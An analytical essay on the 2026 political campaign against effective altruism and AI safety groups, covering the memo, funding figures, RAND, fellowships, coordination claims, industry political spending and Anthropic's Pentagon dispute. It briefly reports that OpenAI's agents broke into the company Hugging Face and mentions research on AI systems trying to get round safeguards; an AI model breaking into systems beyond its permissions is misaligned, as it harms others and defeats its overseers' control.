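The slogan came from an account called DoWCTO, which apparently belongs to the department's chief technology officer. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks repeated his line about the Doomer Industrial Complex.

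In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported on Thursday 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The timing and shared slogans support calling this a campaign, though officials often repeat a president's line without being coordinated. Forlini argues that opponents of regulation were using culture-war rhetoric to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation.

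The following week Altman and Amodei spoke at a UN Security Council session sponsored by France. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that both accepted that no state or company could manage the risks alone and supported international safeguards. At the same time, a memo attacking effective altruism was circulating in the White House.

### A memo written with Trump in mind

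Curi and Caputo obtained the memo and reported on it in Axios on 24 September. They describe its unnamed author as a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. They say the author drafted it "with Trump in mind", so the president seems to have been the intended reader.

The document is therefore better evidence of what an ally thought would persuade Trump than of government policy. Later coverage blurred this distinction. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP published in Khaleej Times, calls it simply "a White House memo".

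According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo's author accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over living ones and possible machine minds over Americans. The author names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network and calls Anthropic's ties to the movement "the Anthropic knot".

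Some effective altruists think shrimp may be able to suffer. People farm and catch so many shrimp that even a small chance of suffering, multiplied by the number of animals, could make their welfare an important cause. Longtermists reason about extinction in the same way. Many people find the conclusion about shrimp absurd, which makes it a sensible target for someone who wants to discredit the method quickly.

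The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and legal protections for "digital minds", though Curi and Caputo note that its author doesn't directly connect them with Amodei. It mentions Bankman-Fried too. Much of this is irrelevant to whether advanced AI is dangerous, but it would help convince a conservative reader that the people who say it is are not on his side.

Press accounts differ on the source of the insult "globalist." Yáñez-Richards attributes it to the memo, but Axios attributes it to an unnamed person close to the administration, who was describing Amodei's approach to innovation.

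People at Anthropic had been distancing themselves from effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Both remarks bear on the memo's claim that Anthropic shares the movement's values, but not on its argument about the values themselves.

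Officials and their allies have made at least six separate accusations against effective altruism. A person could accept some and reject the rest, so it helps to take them one at a time.

### Self-interest

Sacks is the main source of this charge, and he relies on the familiar argument that compliance costs hurt small companies most. A hypothetical rule that cost every AI developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half from a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Open models are even more exposed, because a developer who gives a model away can't supervise the people who use it, and a rule requiring such supervision would amount to a ban on open models. Anthropic could comply, face fewer competitors and still look responsible.

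Clark replies that the rules can include thresholds that protect start-ups. That is a good answer for SB 53, a transparency law for the largest developers. It applies to Anthropic itself and to rivals that can easily afford to comply, so it removes hardly any competition. The reply works less well for a licensing system, which the comparison with a DMV suggests, because officials who decide who may build or use the most powerful models can keep a newcomer out altogether. Thresholds also stop protecting a start-up once it grows past them.

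Sacks also argues that separate laws in each state would create a "patchwork" and slow everyone down. That could be true even if nobody has a bad motive. Clark, who prefers one federal standard, partly agrees.

Sacks has also faced questions about self-interest. According to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, the Office of Government Ethics required his venture firm to sell only some of its AI holdings. The firm still has stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and some of his colleagues in the administration privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. A financial interest wouldn't make his argument about compliance costs wrong, just as Anthropic's commercial interests don't make Clark wrong about the dangers of AI.

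The same report describes a plan for a regulator funded by the industry. Musk, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg took their concerns to Trump and got the plan stalled. Large companies evidently don't all expect to benefit from regulation, even by the sort of body they could hope to capture.

### Covert influence

Krishnan's complaint that safety groups "sneak in" national laws through California rests on how companies respond to state law. California is too big a market to abandon, and maintaining a separate model for one state would be awkward, so a rule made in Sacramento can govern products in Texas, where voters had no say in it. Sacks's Doomer Industrial Complex adds a claim about money. If the same donors pay for the research, the advocacy and the policy advice, then ten organisations that raise the same alarm may amount to one opinion.

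In May 2026 some of Trump's allies made a version of this charge against Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safety among conservatives. More than 60 people loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, which led some Trump allies to wonder whether it was "astroturf", a supposedly grassroots campaign that hides wealthy interests.

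In California, Anthropic openly supported SB 53, the legislature passed it and the governor signed it. Some people dislike the effects, but the process was public, so "sneak" is the wrong word. Effective altruists also deny that anyone directs the movement. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which, according to Khaleej Times, supports the movement without directing it. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

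This answers the idea of a plot better than it answers the worry about money. A few large funders can shape a field without giving orders, because applicants learn what gets a grant. Judging whether that has happened here requires records of who paid for what.

### A cult

The memo portrays the movement as fringe and cultish, according to Curi and Caputo, and the New York Post has called it a "wacky cult". Michael's term "dystopian" is a related criticism without the religious connotation. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, has likened the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, Yáñez-Richards reports.

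The insults reflect a serious worry that people who believe they are preventing the end of the world can justify almost anything, because no ordinary harm weighs much against extinction. The danger is greater if they live and work mostly among people who agree with them, since their friends are less likely to point out bad arguments. Sankar's comparison makes some sense on this point, because communists also excused present suffering by appealing to an enormous future good. But he was describing people who publish reports and lobby legislators, and to support the comparison he would need some sign that they were prepared to use force.

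Critics outside Trump's camp include a Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company. He told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

Robinson accepts part of the criticism. He told AFP that effective altruism's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret and that the movement should explain them better. Shanil Wijesinghe, who was attending an effective altruism conference in New York, said the movement was based on values rather than identity and that its members interpret those values differently.

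Singer replies that, according to GiveWell, donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and these gifts will save an estimated 340,000 lives. He also notes that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, was already warning in the 1950s that machines might escape human control. The charity figures are GiveWell's own estimates, and saving lives from malaria doesn't show that anyone is right about AI, but the figures do make it difficult to dismiss the whole movement as a doomsday sect.

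### Globalism

Globalism is the charge that comes closest to describing something effective altruists believe. Singer used the example of a drowning child to argue that distance makes no moral difference. American nationalists think it does, at least for governments, which tax their own citizens and answer to them at elections. On that view, an official who treated a stranger in Bangladesh and a voter in Ohio as equally important would be failing at the job. Some effective altruists have also advocated open borders, as Forlini notes, so the disagreement sometimes extends to policy.

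The memo's phrase "foreigners over citizens" overstates the effective altruist position, which is to give foreigners equal weight. Effective altruists often send money abroad because it buys more there, and Singer says that some charities are hundreds of times more effective than others. They are also mostly deciding what to do with their own money, so someone can give a tenth of her salary to a clinic in Malawi and still expect her government to look after Americans first.

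The line about hypothetical future people is fairer, at least as a description of the movement's longtermists.

It is less clear how this bears on AI policy. An AI system that killed everyone would kill Americans too, so even a strict nationalist would have strong reason to prevent it. Amodei also appeals to national interest when he addresses the administration. In the statement quoted by Nextgov, he said that Anthropic and the administration both wanted powerful AI to benefit "the American people" and to secure the country's lead.

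### Left-wing partisanship

Krishnan's remark about a lobby allied with the left has some support in the survey that found about 70% of the movement's members lean left, and in Anthropic's record. Nolan reports that the company repeatedly opposed an administration-backed proposal to block state regulation of AI for a decade, and that Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks went further and accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

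Curi and Caputo write that the White House and its allies think Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". One senior official told them that when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. It isn't obvious how much of this is politics and how much is personal dislike.

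Amodei replied in his October statement that the company hires experts from both major parties and bases its decisions on expertise, The Decoder reports. He promised that its models were not politically biased and wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics". But according to one critical account quoted in the Washington Examiner, groups in this field "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while their donors and policies remain overwhelmingly Democratic.

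This suspicion is reasonable in particular cases, but as a general rule it makes the charge almost impossible to disprove, because concern about AI is called partisan if only Democrats share it and infiltration if Republicans do too. The Humans First letter is a better test than a list of employees. Bannon and the other signatories had established reputations on the right, and they asked for government approval before a model's release, a much stronger measure than SB 53. Effective altruists may have helped to start the group, but that doesn't make the signatories' fears insincere.

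### Helping China

This accusation is the most important one for policy because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Sacks said in October 2025 that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and technical expertise to beat the United States in AI. Suppose he is right, and American developers slow down for a year while Chinese ones carry on. The dangerous systems would still arrive, perhaps a little later, but the Chinese government would have more influence over them. The United States would have given up its lead without making the world safer, so even a sincere campaign for caution could do great harm.

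Trump makes a cruder version of the argument. Yáñez-Richards reports that he denounced a supposed conspiracy against data centres, which he said helped only China. Data centres matter to the race because developers need them to train and run their models. But an accusation of conspiracy needs evidence that people are working together, and local residents can decide on their own to oppose a large building near their homes.

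Amodei replies that he wants America to stay ahead and that Anthropic does no business with firms linked to the Chinese state. He has also taken a harder line against China than the administration on advanced chips, urging tighter export controls and criticising its handling of them. His position is at least consistent, because a country that slows its rival's progress can be more cautious itself.

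His September 2026 call for a slowdown is more vulnerable to Sacks's objection. He and Altman told the Security Council that they supported international safeguards, which would answer the objection if China agreed to them and kept its word. Neither side can be confident that China would. Sacks's argument is strongest against people who want the United States to stop alone, and much weaker against a plan that binds both countries and lets each check on the other.

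### Profit, ideology or hoax?

Officials have given three explanations of why people warn about AI, and the same person couldn't easily fit all three. Sacks originally accused Anthropic of spreading fear to make money. Michael says that the push for safety comes from a deep-rooted ideology, which suggests that its supporters are sincere. Trump calls the danger a hoax and compares it with accusations that he regards as invented by his enemies.

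Sacks has used more than one of these accounts himself. In November 2025 he blamed rich donors, who are giving money away, and in August 2026 he again blamed a company that wants to shut out its competitors. Both accounts could be true if the movement sincerely wants strict rules and Anthropic sees that it can profit from them. But that would weaken the claim of fear-mongering, because many of the people spreading the fear would actually feel it.

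What the government should do also depends on whether the problem is profit or ideology. Officials could test for a profit motive by writing rules that exempt small companies and seeing whether Anthropic still supports them. If the problem is ideology, they need to argue about the technology to show that the beliefs are false. Attacking the movement's character doesn't test the motive or disprove the beliefs.

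White House officials were themselves divided over AI risks. In May 2026 Sacks persuaded Trump, reportedly in a last-minute call, to scrap an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, were unhappy about this and later got Trump to sign a slimmed-down version. Bessent worried that hackers could use AI to do serious damage to the banking system. According to the Journal's report in Hindustan Times, he and Wiles then met other officials almost daily to discuss the risks and possible guardrails, and White House officials held regular calls with Altman and with executives at Anthropic.

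None of these officials is known as an effective altruist. They worried mostly about cyberattacks rather than extinction, so they could consistently think that the danger of cyberattacks was real and the danger of extinction imaginary. In September, Trump posted that AI needed no guardrail except himself, which ruled out other guardrails against either danger. His chief of staff and his Treasury Secretary were trying to persuade him to accept some at the time.

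## Is there an uncontrolled network of influence?

David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" combines four claims: that AI safety groups depend on the same few donors, that effective altruists have placed their people in government, that the groups coordinate, and that they are accountable to no one. The claim about donors is true. The claim about government is true of some people and offices, though they were more open about it than "infiltrate" suggests. The evidence of coordination mostly shows that people in a small field know each other and plan their publicity. Lack of accountability is a fair complaint about large donors, and it applies equally to the people who fund the other side.

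### Where the billion dollars comes from

In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She traced much of their money to a small circle of donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum), and Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing "existential risk" from AI, such as the risk of human extinction.

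Weiss-Blatt showed her arithmetic in a post on X, which survives on a bookmarks page called *Test Information Space*. She began with two summaries of public data, totaling $500 million and $883 million. Both left out $665 million that she attributes to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Adding it brings the totals to about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion (she gives $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion).

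The claim of "over $1 billion" depends on including the Future of Life Institute, because both totals are below $1 billion without it. Weiss-Blatt gives no dates in the post and doesn't say whether the institute has spent the $665 million or only received it. Any unspent money has not yet paid for persuasion. The $383 million gap between her two starting figures also suggests that there is no settled rule for what counts as AI safety spending.

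Weiss-Blatt names Coefficient Giving, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest donor, so its own figures are a useful check. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), a total of $519 million. Other people draw the boundaries differently. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about $400 million for 2025, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a total of $336 million for the funder's support of safety research. On any of these counts, a billion dollars from several donors over several years is believable.

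If anything, the figure is now too low. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving still considers AI safety underfunded. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave some $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The estimate comes from an appeal to new donors, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to stress the shortage, and growth in AI safety funding since then has presumably narrowed the gap a good deal.

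Sacks has a much weaker case when he calls all this "propaganda money", because some of it pays for research. The funder's grant records, in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, include $4.1 million for Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, and $775,000 for a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Redwood Research received $36.6 million in November 2025, about a tenth of what Coefficient says it committed to AI safety that year. Redwood works on ways to keep an AI system's actions safe even if the system is trying to get round the safeguards.

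Some of the money does pay for persuasion. Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna support policy advocacy "and even lobbying", according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Critics also point to journalism. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, attacks the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets a significant part of its funding from Coefficient. Tarbell pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports and places fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News.

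A newsroom that accepts a reporter whose salary is paid by someone else should worry about the effect on its coverage. But The Dossier also mentions that the articles end with a line naming the grant, so readers can allow for it. At $7,600 per article, a billion dollars would buy more than 130,000 articles, so journalism can only be a small part of the total.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism has a different defence, which is that AI isn't where most of the money goes. He told AFP that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years, as Khaleej Times reports. That fits Coefficient's past. It gave away over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, according to Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so AI safety took about a third. It fits 2026 less well. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, expects to give away $2 billion this year, about half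 of it to the health charities that GiveWell recommends. If AI safety also gets more than $1 billion, the two causes are about level. (That would leave nothing for Coefficient's other causes, so at least one of the forecasts must be loose.)

### What a shared funder can and can't tell us

AI safety funding is very concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists roughly $550 million of giving by the main funders in 2025, about 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. Its compiler warns that some sums appear twice, because one funder may give to another that passes the money on. A total of a billion dollars could include the same double counting. Still, the concentration isn't in dispute, since Coefficient itself admits to being "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy.

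An outsider can't tell whether Coefficient directs the groups it funds just from the fact that they share its views. A funder may choose groups that already agree with it, in which case the grant helps them grow without changing their minds. Or a group may adjust its views to get the grant. Both produce the same pattern of matching money and opinions.

Better evidence would be a group that changed its position after a grant, lost its funding after a disagreement, or accepted conditions on what it could publish. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which makes a detailed case against the movement, contains no such example.

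Maps of the network make a shared funder look more sinister than it is. If a map links every pair of groups that share a donor, ten grants to ten groups produce 45 lines. Coefficient made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025. If each had gone to a different group, the map would need 25,425 lines, all representing one foundation's decisions. The groups may never have spoken to each other, but a reader who sees that many lines will naturally imagine hundreds of groups in constant contact.

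However, some groups owe a lot to Coefficient. It helped Redwood get started and still funds it, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Such an organisation would find it hard to fall out with its donor. Coefficient says that many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so they evidently see the problem.

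Coefficient admits in the same appeal that it sometimes finds good opportunities that Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, prefers not to support. For example, it says some conservative groups "might do influential and helpful work on AI policy" but may not suit Good Ventures. It openly asks other donors to step in. But the admission helps the administration's case, because if the dominant donors pass over conservative groups, the field will lean left even if every grantee says what it believes. Sriram Krishnan's complaint about a lobby allied with the left can therefore be partly right without a conspiracy.

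### Jason Matheny and RAND

Jason Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on policy. In 2017, while working at IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, he gave a talk to an effective altruism forum. He said that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" for effective altruists, and that even "fairly junior positions" could have incredible influence. He also described a way to influence government from outside, through contractors and think tank experts.

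Fox News reported on the talk in September 2025. It quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who accused Matheny of being "very deliberate about inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview" into government and its contractors, and of carrying out every one of the talk's calls to "infiltrate" them.

Matheny is a leading effective altruist whose own career fits the advice he gave. In 2021 and 2022 he held three posts on technology and national security in the Biden administration, at the White House, its science office and the National Security Council. He then became head of RAND, one of the best-known think tanks in the country. Coefficient Giving, an effective altruist funder, lists RAND among the organisations it has supported, for work on AI security such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

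The official's charge about other people has much less evidence behind it. Fox News names nobody whom Matheny inserted anywhere, and the official is anonymous, so readers can't judge what he or she knew. "Infiltrate" also implies concealment, but Matheny was speaking to an audience about taking ordinary government jobs. Other people with a cause, such as conservative lawyers and environmentalists, also encourage their young supporters to go into government, and their opponents complain about it in much the same terms. The Fox News report has no example of officials hiding their loyalties or serving a donor against their employer, which would be a scandal.

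RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny believes in a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson said that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached the subject, and that much of its recent work concerned the priorities in Trump's own AI Action Plan. RAND depends on being welcome in Washington whoever is president, so it would say something like this in any case. But readers can check its list of work for the plan, which covers secure data centres and energy as well as AI evaluations.

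The best-documented influence is on Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Fox News cites Politico's reporting that RAND officials helped to write it. RAND denies that Matheny, its chief executive, had any role, but confirms that its researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. In both accounts, people from a think tank with EA funding contributed to the order. The accounts differ on who drafted it and whether Matheny took part.

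Fox News quotes the order's statement that people can only get the benefits of AI if they mitigate its substantial risks as evidence of EA thinking. Almost everyone would agree with that statement, including most of Trump's officials. The order also warned about fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and weaker competition, which were mainly concerns of unions, civil rights groups and the Democratic Party. RAND's analysts influenced the order, but so did many other contributors.

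### Fellowships and training courses

Fellowships are a more systematic way of getting people into government than a chief executive's connections. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A fellow works for the office or agency for about a year, but somebody else pays the salary.

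Congress has accepted fellows from scientific societies since the 1970s, because its offices have small budgets and few technical staff. The office chooses the fellow, and the member of Congress still decides how to vote. Critics object that a junior adviser who knows about AI may have a lot of influence over a member who doesn't, and that a donor with strong views on regulation is paying for the advice. Both of these concerns seem right. The obvious remedy, which costs nothing, is for the office to say publicly who pays the fellow.

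Training courses supply people for the same route. Coefficient has funded MATS, a research programme that says 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, including in the US government. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for a fund run by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, says the fund's grantees have built up government capacity "through talent pipelines".

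People in the movement have also said that quiet work matters more than publicity. *lukeprog's quick takes*, a defense of Open Philanthropy's grants posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that most concrete progress on the worst risks comes from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". Its examples include export controls on chips and, arguably, the government AI safety institutes. Critics could readily cite this as evidence of hidden influence, but nearly all policy work happens behind the scenes, and lukeprog was writing on a public forum.

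Effective altruists set out to put people into government and partly succeeded. It is harder to say how much difference this made. Trump revoked Biden's order, along with whatever RAND had contributed to it, in his first week.

### Maps, marriages and an 18-minute gap

Critics have tried to show that the groups act together as well as think alike. Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of entities, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. She concludes that the network is "not a grassroots movement" and is run from the top down. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister".

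The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, makes the fullest case for coordination, describing the summer of 2026 as a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill for an AI "kill switch". On 28 July about 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which two nonprofits helped organise. METR and Redwood published their investigation of the break-in in August. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay followed in September.

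The newspaper connects these events to effective altruism through grants, former jobs, marriages and accounts on the movement's online forum. There are many ties, and some are substantial. For example, Encode AI, one of the two nonprofits that helped with the letter, gets money from Tallinn's fund and from the Future of Life Institute. A forum account is much weaker evidence, since critics of the movement can open one too.

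The newspaper's best evidence concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, so he had clearly arranged the interview in advance. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three users reposted the announcement within 15 minutes, including Encode AI's general counsel. It is hard to believe that all three found it by chance, and some sympathisers probably knew it was coming.

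This amounts to a planned media launch, which is how companies announce products and how many whistleblowers go public. It doesn't show that Coxon's plan was connected to Lieu's bill, or to an investigation that OpenAI itself had invited Redwood and METR to conduct. The sequence also began with a real break-in by OpenAI's own system, which no campaigner arranged. People who had worried about such an incident for years were always going to respond quickly. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed him. Altman and Musk dislike each other, so a forum account isn't enough evidence that both were part of a plot.

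Mapping by association also has no natural stopping point. According to a critical essay from the left in The New Republic, Peter Thiel and Musk have both publicly embraced and funded parts of the movement. Thiel also co-founded the Stanford Review as a student, so the newspaper's own method would place it two steps away from effective altruism.

DataRepublican, a conservative writer who announced her own map of the network in September 2026, relies more on the movement's philosophy. She starts from the common worry that fear of extinction can justify almost anything, and concludes that effective altruists might feel obliged to stop AI development "by any means necessary". This is a poor prediction, because so many effective altruists work for the companies that build AI.

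They also disagree in public, sometimes about the most important decisions. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give the government's AI institute $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, and require transparency from AI developers along the lines of California's SB 53. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far and reported that the safety community was divided over whether it was good enough. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses.)

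Other disputes concern what to say and what to fund. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of 3,467 British adults in which human extinction scored 14 out of 100 for making people willing to act, the lowest of the AI harms. The post urges campaigners to stop leading with extinction, the movement's central worry. Tallinn wants speed limits, off-switches and committees with a veto over AI development, while much of Coefficient's money goes to technical research that companies can use as they continue to build AI.

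These disagreements count against central control, but they don't rule out a common cause, because allies can disagree about tactics and still want the same thing. The conservative campaign group Humans First gives better reason for suspicion. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it a creation of effective altruists in disguise. If its founders did not disclose their ties, its supporters have a right to feel misled.

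### Who can hold the donors to account?

Nobody elected Moskovitz or Tuna, and if they make a bad decision about AI policy, voters can't remove them and customers can't take their business elsewhere. Coefficient publishes many of its grants, but the bulletin's compiler could not find out how much it gives in unpublished AI safety grants. A member of Congress who suspects the funder of having too much influence therefore has only an incomplete list of its grants to examine.

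Redwood's investigation of OpenAI shows why this matters. Berger told Smith that building guardrails is a natural job for philanthropy because government won't move as fast. About the AI companies, he added, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." That's reasonable as far as it goes. But it means that a private donor had paid for one of the two outside bodies that examined the most serious incident of the year. (METR, the other, has close ties of its own to the companies it tests.)

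The donor, Moskovitz, also had an interest in a competitor, having invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India reports that the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year so that any large return would go to philanthropy, and to avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. This removes the motive of personal profit but doesn't entirely remove the conflict, since the couple will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. OpenAI knew enough about Redwood to invite it in, and evidently didn't think the donor's stake in Anthropic disqualified it.

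Still, "uncontrolled" goes too far. American charities have to file public tax returns and may not support candidates. To get a law passed or a model's release blocked, the groups have to convince a legislature, an agency or a company, any of which can refuse.

A more awkward dependence is coming, because groups that examine Anthropic's products could soon be funded by its co-founders. Anthropic has now gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is more than five times what Coefficient has given to all causes since 2014. Much of the money could go to groups linked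 with effective altruism, including some that examine Anthropic's products.

TNW points out that if AI shares fall, the money for checking AI systems will shrink too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), the founder of the funding platform Manifund asks his colleagues how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One reply mentions an estimate of 10% and suggests that the true figure is higher. If these sums arrive, it will be at least as reasonable to worry that the AI industry has too much control over safety groups as to worry, as Sacks does, about their control over the industry.

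### The industry's own complex

Opponents of AI regulation also share donors, have allies in government and a good deal of money, and show signs of coordinated messaging.

| Money | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | Spent on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October 2026 |
| Leading the Future | More than $31 million | In hand at the end of June 2026 |
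| Innovation Council Action | More than $100 million | Planned spending on Republicans in the 2026 midterms |
| AI executives, investors and one company | About $41 million | Gifts to MAGA Inc. during 2025 |

The first two figures come from *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The $48 million is from an analysis shared exclusively with Axios, and Curi doesn't say who produced it. That total includes Guardrails Alliance, a group with support from technology workers that has raised $11.7 million. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates directly. Technology executives and investors back it, and it has supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

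Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports Innovation Council Action's plans and says the group has Sacks's blessing. The group may not carry them out, and Curi found that supporters of faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected. But the two sides are much more evenly matched in elections than Coefficient's billion suggests, because charities can't put that money into campaigns.

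MAGA Inc. is Trump's super PAC. According to The New Republic's summary of an investigation by The Lever, Tools for Humanity, one of Altman's companies, gave it $5 million shortly before the inauguration. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz then gave $500,000 each and, a month later, another $5 million. Musk gave $5 million in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the largest amount, $25 million, in September.

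Brockman had also planned a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, but withdrew it, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. Even without it, he was a major donor to both the president's political operation and the industry's main election fund. If Moskovitz had done the equivalent under a Democratic president, Sacks would surely have put it at the centre of his map.

The industry has also had allies in government, including the venture investors Sacks and Krishnan. Their defenders can say, as Matheny's do, that a government needs people who understand the technology.

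Some messaging also appears coordinated. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reports that more than a dozen conservative influencers posted suspiciously similar attacks in January 2026 on a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Somebody may have paid for the posts, or the influencers may have copied one another. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* alleges that people connected with Leading the Future were behind a network of anonymous accounts that made personal attacks. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the industry, so its allegation needs the same caution as the Stanford Review's.

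The point about shared funders is as much a defense of the industry as of its critics. Donors gave to MAGA Inc. before the government withdrew its reporting rule, but they may have supported Trump because they already liked his policy.

However, a large gift to the president's super PAC from people he regulates is more worrying than a grant of the same size to researchers, because a president can drop a rule on his own authority, while a think tank can only recommend one. On the other hand, everyone knows that an AI investor wants fewer rules and can discount what he says, but a report from RAND looks neutral, and few readers will check who paid for it.

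Some money on both sides is hard to trace. Super PACs have to name their donors, but they can take money from 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which generally don't name theirs. Guardrails Alliance has both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). According to the Stanford Review, the Jobs and Democracy PAC gets most of its money from Public First, a 501(c)(4) whose main funder is Anthropic. A law requiring these nonprofits to name their large donors would do more to expose covert influence than another map, and it would also cover the industry's groups.

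## Was Anthropic punished for its ties to effective altruism?

Anthropic was probably not punished only for its ties to effective altruism. It already had those ties in July 2025, when the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The department acted against the company seven months later, after Anthropic had refused to allow two military uses of its models and publicly defended the refusal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked effective altruism when he announced the punishment, and dislike of the movement may have made the punishment harsher. One federal court has since ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while another has ruled that the Pentagon had the right to exclude a supplier that would not accept its terms.

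### Two limits in a military contract

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the best account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work.

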